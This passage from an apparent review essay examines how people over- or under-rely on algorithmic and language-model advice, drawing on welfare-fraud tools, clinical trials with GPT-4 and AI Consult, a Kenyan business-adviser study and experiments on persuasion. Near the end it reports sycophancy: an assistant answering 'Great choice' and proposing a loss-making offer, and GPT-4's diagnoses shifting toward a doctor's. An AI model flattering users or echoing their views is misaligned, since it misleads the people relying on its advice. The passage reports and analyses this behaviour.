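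Software still made a difference by letting the Australian department pursue people without paying an officer to examine each file, a cost that would otherwise have limited how many debts it could raise. The Dutch case also shows that having a person make the final decision can provide little protection. The European Union has since adopted a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI systems, but merely requiring an official to decide each case would not have helped these parents, because officials were already deciding their cases.

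### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested whether officials also misuse advice through what they call selective adherence, following it more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Such an official could reject many of a tool's recommendations and still harm minorities by accepting the wrong ones about them.

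In their first experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave members of the Dutch public a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. They found no evidence of automation bias, which here meant following the algorithm more than the expert. This is a narrower test than the flight simulator experiments, which compared people with and without an aid. Participants who relied too much on both the algorithm and the expert would also have shown no difference.

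The second experiment, which Romeo and Conti's review includes, again found no automation bias. Participants followed negative advice more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The algorithm neither created nor removed the prejudice, although governments often adopt such tools hoping to make decisions more neutral.

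The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, is the closest to a benefits office. The participants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare-benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the researchers had no results for civil servants from before the scandal. Professional training could also explain the difference from the public, and some participants may have been careful because they recognised what the experiment was about.

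Another Dutch experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, gave police officers recommendations from a mock system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. Relying on intuition in this way can protect people from a faulty system if the officer's intuition is sound, but it also means a fair system may do little to correct a prejudiced officer.

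The conditions for selective adherence existed in the Dutch tax authority. Officials who checked an application could see the applicant's nationality in the file, and some of them referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare-benefit applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks or other supervision, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The figure does not show whether officials also followed the model's selections more readily for some groups. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how officials treated parents of Dutch and foreign descent whose applications contained the same mistake.

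## Doctors given a language model

The imaging programs gave doctors one number, mark or label to accept or reject. A language model can list several possible diagnoses, give reasons for each and answer questions about them, so a doctor can compare those reasons with what the patient said. The evidence ranges from studies in which doctors solve written cases to a trial with thousands of patients in Kenya.

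### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from the end of 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual reference works. The other half had only the reference works. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps.

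The doctors' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also gave the same cases directly to GPT-4, which had a median score of 92%. In their statistical analysis, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 30 points.

This looks like under-reliance, since a doctor who copied GPT-4's answers would have outscored most colleagues, but the doctors may never have seen answers that good. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several attempts, while the doctors had to write their own, and more than half of them used such chatbots less than once a month or had hardly tried one. Part of the model's lead may also have come from writing fuller lists of findings, because the final diagnosis earned at most two points, while the findings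 for and against each candidate diagnosis could earn more in total.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better set-up would help. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then produce a table of where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Doctors averaged 85% if they saw the model's analysis before giving their own, 82% if they answered first, and 75% with reference works alone. The model alone averaged 87%, so the trial found augmentation (doctors did better with the model than without it) but no synergy (they did not do better than the model alone).

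Everett and colleagues credit the set-up for the improvement, because the underlying model was about as good as the one in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but they didn't test an ordinary chatbot for comparison, and doctors had become more used to the technology. About 39% of their participants used generative AI at least weekly, while 16% of Goh's used ChatGPT that often. One group of doctors scored 75% before seeing the model's analysis and 82% after, so some of that rise could have come from looking at the case a second time. A second look can't explain the 85% scored by the doctors who saw the analysis first.

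### Doctors who received wrong advice

GPT-4 did well on those six cases, so they show little about what doctors do when a language model is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences tested this in the summer of 2025 by planting errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically.

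Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

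The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where they got the same advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

But the trial had no group without ChatGPT. The comparison doctors received good advice on every case, so some of the gap may reflect the help the other group missed rather than harm from the errors. For example, a doctor who would have got a case wrong alone, and also got it wrong with bad advice, still adds to the gap. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training reduced the effect of wrong advice, only that the training did not remove it.

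A Spanish experiment came closer to measuring the effect of the wrong advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. An assistant running on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it listened to every conversation. In a random selection of consultations, the doctor saw its suggested diagnoses and questions to ask. In the others, its suggestions were hidden from the doctor but available to the researchers, so they knew what it would have advised. The assistant made its mistakes without the researchers planting them.

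| | Doctor saw the suggestions | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's when it was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's when it was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the assistant was wrong but its suggestion was hidden, doctors still made the same mistake in 40% of consultations. Hard cases evidently mislead people and models in similar ways. Without this comparison, the researchers might have blamed the assistant for all 29 shared mistakes in the consultations where its suggestions were visible, though most would probably have happened anyway. Doctors shared the assistant's mistakes about 17 points more often when they could see its suggestions. This is consistent with over-reliance, but with so few consultations it could also be chance.

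The assistant was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations but still helped doctors overall. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the correct one was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62% without it. This comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up. One of the affiliations on the paper is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

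The gain was largest on the hardest cases, and on the easiest quarter doctors did slightly worse with the assistant. The tool may help most where doctors struggle, but chance could also produce this pattern, because the researchers defined difficulty by how often the doctors without the assistant had failed. If those few doctors got a case wrong by bad luck, it would count as hard, and the assistant would seem to have helped the doctors who then did better with it. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as an idea for further research.

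### Cues about when to doubt the model

If doctors follow wrong advice because they can't tell it from right advice, a signal that distinguishes the two should help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a signal with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors again worked on six cases and could consult recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

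The only difference between the two groups was that one also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, which was meant to give the doctors a realistic starting expectation. The second was a rating of the recommendation for the case in front of them, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. This was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

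Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). This figure averages over right and wrong recommendations, so we can't tell from it whether the cues made doctors reject more errors, accept more good advice, or both. If the cues had no effect on the three sound recommendations, they raised scores on the three wrong ones by about 15 points. If they also made doctors doubt some sound advice, the improvement on the wrong ones must have been larger. A hospital would need to know which, because its recommendations would hopefully be wrong much less than half the time, and cues that made doctors doubt good advice could then do more harm than good.

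The case-specific rating can help doctors identify which recommendations to doubt, unlike the constant "Verify" label that made no difference in Skitka's second flight experiment. Because the rating is a second opinion from three other models, the trial tested more than a change in presentation. The trial also tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much the benchmark figure contributed.

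The rating may have looked better than it would in practice because the researchers chose the errors, and the three rating models had no particular tendency to make them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because the case is misleading, other models may make the same mistake and give the wrong recommendation a green light.

### How AI Consult checks a clinician's notes

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model reads clinicians' notes during the visit and alerts them when something looks wrong. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, and who treat conditions ranging from coughs to high blood pressure.

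Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain the steps. The clinician types into the electronic record as usual. Whenever they finish an important field, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the prescription, and click elsewhere, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. It adds instructions with a summary of relevant clinical guidelines and examples of good and bad entries. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour, and an action to consider:

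- Green means that the model found no concern, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or leave it.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A message covers the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

Suppose a clinician describes a child's cough but records no temperature. A red alert prompts the clinician to add it. The clinician does so, diagnoses a common cold and prescribes an antibiotic. A second red alert flags the drug as probably unnecessary, and the clinician can then remove it or keep it.

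Penda arrived at this design through trial and error. From 2019 it had used fixed decision trees for some common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve quality, these raised the clinics' adherence to guidelines from about 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered few of the problems that patients brought. The first version of AI Consult, in 2024, could comment on any visit, but only when a clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

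The current version runs automatically, without the clinician asking for it. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories. Penda relaxed the threshold because clinicians who see too many alerts start to dismiss them all.

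### The study of 39,849 visits

Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians in early 2025 and compared their visits with those of clinicians without it. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. Independent doctors checked the notes for errors. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

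Those figures imply that about a third of the visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error, so the tool had many errors to catch. Clinicians with the tool also improved during the study even before they received its feedback on a visit. The share of their visits whose first result included a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to examine patients better, which would be the opposite of deskilling, or they may have learned only what to write down to avoid the alert.

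Seven employees of OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, wrote the study with staff from Penda and Nairobi County, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. When the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead of doctors to look for errors, the measured benefit was larger, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

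### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025, with patients' health as the main outcome. The team, which included three of the Penda staff behind the earlier study, assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial.

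Research assistants telephoned patients three and 14 days after the visit. A case counted as a treatment failure if, within those 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Experienced family doctors decided which cases met this definition without knowing which group each patient was in.

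| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Hospitalisation or death within 14 days | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Feverish patients with correct antibiotic use | 42% | 46% |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 20% | 24% |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Young children assessed for malnutrition who were diagnosed with it | 38% | 36% |

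None of these differences was statistically significant. The treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment the tool was associated with 23% lower odds of failure. Both results can be right because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% in the other. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic for other reasons, the AI group's overall failure rate will look worse even if the tool helps. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and clinicians, and it favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics.

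Even so, the estimate is uncertain. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may have prevented some failures or had no effect.

The notes clearly improved. Family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they gave a better rating to the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

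### Better notes without clearly better health

The simplest reason for the missing benefit is that the trial was too small to detect a modest one. The researchers had planned for a tool that halves treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. By the same method, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would have taken more than four times as many patients. Hospitalisations and deaths were rarer still, affecting only 31 patients in the trial. Two independent academics calculated that detecting a modest effect on these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. The team decided not to extend the trial.

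The same numbers limit the trial's evidence on safety. The reviewers attributed no serious event to the tool, which is reassuring about common harms, but the trial could easily have missed a rare one. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the similar rates as proof that care is equally safe with and without the tool.

Many patients in primary care would also recover whatever the clinician did, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The earlier study's error rates support him. If more than half of visits contain a treatment error but only about 2% end in treatment failure, most of the errors do no harm that a phone call two weeks later would reveal. Some may do harm later. An unnecessary antibiotic contributes to drug resistance, and untreated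 high blood pressure may cause a stroke years afterwards, so 14 days is too short to see the benefit of preventing such errors.

But a longer follow-up would help only if clinicians had changed what they did, and the evidence for that is weaker than the ratings suggest. The family doctors rated the notes, which AI Consult is meant to improve, and its interface let clinicians copy suggestions into the record. A clinician who adds a missing detail or a standard follow-up plan will get a better rating, even if the patient leaves with the same drugs. The tool made no clear difference to the specific decisions in the table, where the researchers could count prescriptions and diagnoses. Some of those groups were very small, with only 59 patients receiving malaria drugs, so the study could have missed a real improvement there too.

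The clinicians also didn't take much of the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. They rated the advice as unsafe to some degree in only 42 alerts, so very few of the unjustified responses can have come from following bad advice. Most were cases of under-reliance, in which clinicians set aside good advice.

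The reviewers may have been too strict, since a clinician can know things that aren't in the notes, such as that a patient can't pay for a test. They also examined only red alerts, so they couldn't tell whether, or how often, a wrong green tick reassured a clinician who would otherwise have reconsidered, much as the silent aid did in the flight simulator.

### Whether newer models would change the results

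OpenAI has since released more capable successors to every model in these trials, even ChatGPT-5.1. Goh and Everett used GPT-4, the oldest of them. Qazi's first trial, the Spanish experiment and both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate of what the technology can do.

A newer model would probably give better advice, but in Kenya 92% of red alerts were already sound, and raising that share to 99% would achieve little if clinicians still fully followed only a fifth of them. A better model might help in other ways, by noticing problems that GPT-4o missed or by raising fewer needless alerts, so that clinicians paid more attention to the rest. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for speed, because models that reason for longer might answer after the clinician had moved on. The software can run on other models, so Penda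 could test a newer one without rebuilding it.

On written cases, a more accurate model should raise doctors' scores even if they check it no more carefully. But the experience of pilots and radiologists gives reason to doubt that doctors would still notice the model's mistakes when they are rarer.

### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

The Kenyan clinicians may have stayed independent because they wrote something down before they received the tool's feedback, whereas the doctors in Qazi's trials could read a recommendation before making up their minds. If order explains the difference, a tool that checks decisions would be safer than one that gives advice beforehand. But nobody at Penda received the advice first, so the trial can't separate the effect of order from the other differences. These include the clinicians, the use of real patients and the form of the message,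 since an objection to a plan may be easier to dismiss than a ready-made diagnosis.

AI Consult runs each time the clinician completes a field, so its comments on the patient's history can arrive before the clinician has chosen a diagnosis.

Everett's trial is more informative because it randomised whether doctors saw GPT-4's analysis first. Those who did scored 3 points higher overall, which could be chance, and 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is less likely to be chance. But GPT-4's analysis was good, so doctors who deferred to it more would have scored higher for that reason alone. With a worse model, the same deference would have lowered their scores, so the result doesn't show that giving the advice first is better in general.

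Doctors who answered before seeing the model's analysis could also be misled by bad suggestions. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The order of answering also changed the model's output. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases and found that the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first, but in only 3% when the model did. When the doctor went first, the model was given the doctor's answers, and its own apparently shifted towards them. A second opinion that repeats the first is a poor check and may make a doctor more confident in a mistake. AI Consult could have a related weakness, because it receives only what the clinician recorded. If a clinician overlooks a swelling and doesn't record it, the notes may still look consistent.

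Some evidence from hospitals suggests that AI advice need not dominate a doctor's judgement, even when the doctor sees it first. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Some talked to a chatbot, built on a small OpenAI model, before seeing a specialist. The specialist first read the chatbot's report, which included a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations with the report averaged 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 without the chatbot. The researchers did little better than guessing when they tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot.

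Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions. It is evidence against large changes in how they practised. But if a report usually suggests what the specialist would have written anyway, the notes will look much the same whether or not the specialist followed it. A few specialists who followed a wrong report would also hardly affect the overall pattern.

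To settle the question, researchers would have to randomise the order, as Everett's team did, and measure what happens when the model makes mistakes of its own. They would also need a group in which the model runs but the doctors don't see its answers, as in the Spanish experiment, to find out how many of the shared mistakes the doctors would have made without it.

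## Language models advising on business and everyday questions

Researchers could score the doctors' answers in the medical experiments because the written cases had correct diagnoses. When a shopkeeper asks how to win back customers, there is no known correct answer to score against. Researchers can still test whether advice on such questions helps by giving an adviser to a randomly chosen group of people and comparing their results with everyone else's.

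### A business adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. In the second half of 2023, a random half got free use of a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp. It replied to each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it. The other half got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Only one owner later mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business, so in effect this group had no adviser.

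The final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had performed below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it, while owners of stronger businesses did over 15% better with it.

The weaker owners' loss is better established than the stronger owners' gain. If the assistant had no effect, a gap as large as the gain would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and one as large as the loss less than 1% of the time, based on the p-values in the appendix by Otis and colleagues. The researchers planned the comparison between stronger and weaker businesses before they saw the results. They also planned comparisons by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and found no clear difference in either.

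The owners reported their own revenue and profit, and the surveys covered only the first few months. An owner who spent money on advertising might have earned it back later.

### Why the weaker businesses did worse

Otis and colleagues found no sign that the weaker owners asked worse questions, which would have been the obvious explanation. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. A statistical model trained to predict from the questions whether an owner's business was strong or weak did no better than guessing. It did no better with the assistant's answers either, so the two groups probably received much the same advice.

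Weaker and stronger owners used different suggestions. Without the assistant, 41% of the weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with the assistant described more specific changes. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a different power source for blackouts. The researchers concluded that weaker owners tended to pick generic advice that didn't suit their business. For example, a price cut lowers revenue if it attracts no new customers.

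The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the split itself. The appendix shows that 55% of the stronger owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, a slightly higher share than among the weaker owners who had it. So these measures can't be bad for every business. If they caused the losses, the weaker owners must have used them at the wrong time or in the wrong way, which a word count can't show. Otis and colleagues also arrived at this explanation late. In February 2024, they had blamed the losses on weaker owners asking for help with harder problems.

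The stronger owners seem to have followed the assistant at least as much as the weaker ones did, since words from its advice turned up somewhat more often in their descriptions of what they had changed. The weaker owners' problem looks more like what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which comes from following advice in the wrong cases. Telling them to rely on the assistant less would have spared them some bad ideas but wouldn't have helped them find the good ones.

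A general warning didn't prevent the losses. The researchers told owners beforehand that the assistant's advice could be incorrect or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about what to implement. Everyone with the assistant got this warning, so we can't tell whether the losses would have been larger without it.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to complement AI. He also mentioned some evidence that human coaches can make up for a lack of expertise. He estimated that the assistant costs only a few dollars per user once it is built, so a provider could add some human help and still spend less than on a traditional training programme.

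The evidence is less clear on what kind of expertise matters. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. The model helped on average, and skill in working with the AI predicted who gained most, while prior knowledge and college grades did not. In Kenya, business owners who already used ChatGPT every week gained no more than the others, which suggests that knowledge of the business matters instead. Both results may be right, since studying a subject and running a shop require different kinds of expertise.

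### Consultants with GPT-4 in 2023

An earlier experiment found that weaker performers gained the most. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the April 2023 version of GPT-4 with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks on developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The others studied a company's sales figures and interviews with its staff, then recommended the brand they thought had the most potential for growth.

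The researchers had tested both assignments beforehand. They chose the shoe tasks because GPT-4 did them well. They designed the brand question so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

| | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
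| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand question: correct | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand question: coherence (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The training consisted of videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 well. Consultants who received it did slightly better on the shoe tasks but worse on the brand question, though the second difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the training made them more willing to use GPT-4 without helping them see when it was wrong.

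Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence, meaning how clear and persuasive it was. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about a point and a half higher than those without it. A client who takes a well-argued report as a sign of careful analysis would therefore be more likely to accept a wrong recommendation if the consultant had used GPT-4.

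These results are for GPT-4, an early model. A current one might well answer the brand question correctly, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect models to handle more tasks as they improve. The experiment also included only one task beyond the model's ability, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it, so it can't show how often consultants meet such tasks in their work.

Much of the difference between the Boston Consulting Group and Kenyan results may come from how the two studies measured success. In the shoe tasks, graders scored written answers, which GPT-4 produces well, and nobody had to make the shoe or find out whether it sold. The Kenyan owners had to choose among the suggestions, carry one out and live with the results, so sensible-looking text alone did not benefit them.

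A study of new companies, *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026), found that generative AI led more people to start businesses alone, without a proportional rise in high-quality ventures aimed at growth. This is a reason not to treat the number of new businesses as a measure of good advice. It doesn't mean that the founders decided badly, because some may want a business that stays small.

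### Fewer people answered "I don't know"

A business owner who doubts every suggestion can ignore them all, and some of the weaker owners in Kenya might have done better if they had. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to withhold an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They could always answer "I don't know" or leave the box blank.

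Some participants could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers chose because it got almost all of these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so in the second experiment the researchers showed stored wrong answers to those who asked for advice. The share of "I don't know" answers was 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

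The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table gives the results of the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants. Those playing for money in that experiment saw a reminder of the payments with every question. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

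| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no money | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

When no money was at stake, access to the AI reduced "I don't know" answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by 17 points. So some people gave up answers they would have got right, as well as using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

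The payments made people with the AI more careful. They asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and gave more right answers and more "I don't know" answers. But they still did much worse than people without it. At these rates, a typical participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to answer "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this. In the first, where participants were told about the payments only once, money had no clear effect on that willingness. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. With money at stake, the figures were 38 and 74.

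In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it, as AI summaries do above many search results. When no money was at stake, people who saw the answer said "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who didn't see it, and were right 7% of the time instead of 27%.

The researchers selected the questions because the model got them wrong, so the experiments do not measure the average value of AI advice. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Participants might well have scored higher than people without AI if they had used one of those models.

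Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has found chatbots right about most facts has reason to expect a right answer about a turtle. Under the payment rule, answering pays more on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the advice is more than 50% likely to be right. As in many of the experiments that Hullman and colleagues examined, participants lacked the information to work out the best decision.

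The experiments are better evidence that people rarely recognised that the model might be unable to answer these questions. If the model were usually right, fewer "I don't know" answers would mostly be an improvement, but the researchers haven't tested whether people would then say "I don't know" on the few questions it got wrong.

### Persuasion in conversation

Step 3.5 Flash gave one brief answer to each film question. In an ordinary chat, a user who doubts an answer can object, and the model can respond with further reasons. Those reasons help if the answer is right and the objection comes from a misunderstanding, but they make over-reliance more likely if the answer is wrong, because the user may drop a sound objection.

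Language models are very good at persuading people in text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose the issue, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In one experiment, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children.

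The researchers attribute this advantage mainly to how much information the AI could produce quickly. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. All the conversations were in text, so the experts couldn't use their voice or manner, which may be a large part of how canvassers normally persuade people.

Changing one's mind because of good information isn't over-reliance, and donating to a children's charity isn't obviously a mistake. These experiments also set out to measure persuasion, while a business owner's assistant is meant to give useful advice. But the explanation, if correct, applies to ordinary advice too. A chatbot can answer a doubt with ten plausible points in seconds, and a user who would need an hour to check them may give in, even though the number of points is little evidence that the advice is right.

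### When the model agrees with a mistake

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by adopting a user's view that it should challenge. Researchers call this sycophancy. It can cause over-reliance because the user takes the agreement as independent support for their own idea. In Everett's trial, GPT-4's diagnoses similarly seemed to shift towards the doctor's when the doctor answered first.

Two conversations from the Kenyan trial, which Otis and colleagues reproduce in their appendix, show how hard it can be to tell flattery from good advice. In one, a milk seller was losing customers after passing on a supplier's price increase. The seller picked flexible pricing from the assistant's numbered suggestions. The assistant replied "Great choice" and listed further ideas, including "buy one get one free".

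That offer could ruin a seller whose costs have just gone up. Suppose a litre costs the seller 60 shillings and sells for 70. A customer would pay 70 shillings for two litres that cost the seller 120, a loss of 50 shillings on each sale. The assistant didn't ask about costs before suggesting the offer. The seller didn't mention trying it in later messages.

The praise may have come partly from how the researchers set up the assistant. They told it to treat a number as a request for more tips on that suggestion, and didn't ask it to check whether the choice suited the business. The conversation therefore doesn't measure how much GPT-4 flatters people, but a seller who reads "Great choice" could easily take it as a judgement on the plan.

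The other conversation was with the owner of a fast-food stand, one of the stronger businesses. The assistant had suggested unusual dishes. The owner objected that these would cost more to make and that higher prices might scare away customers on low incomes. The assistant agreed that costs could rise, then suggested cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. The owner's objection led to more practical advice, which is an advantage over a printed guide.

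But if the owner was wrong about what customers would pay, the assistant had failed to correct the mistake. Its only information about those customers was what the owner had typed, so its agreement was not evidence that the objection was sound.

A user can test a model for flattery by giving it the same plan twice, once as someone who favours it and once as someone who doubts it. If the model's verdict changes with the user's opinion, its agreement isn't an independent assessment of the plan. A business owner can reduce the problem by describing the options without revealing which one they prefer.

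## Tools for decisions that many parties share

A business owner who follows bad advice mostly bears the loss alone, but a council that plans flood defences decides for thousands of people who want different things. Homeowners near the sea may care most about walls and levees, while people who fish for a living need the marshes. A tool can name one best plan only if it gives each aim a weight, and even a perfect forecast can't show what those weights should be.

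### How one recommendation hides a value judgement

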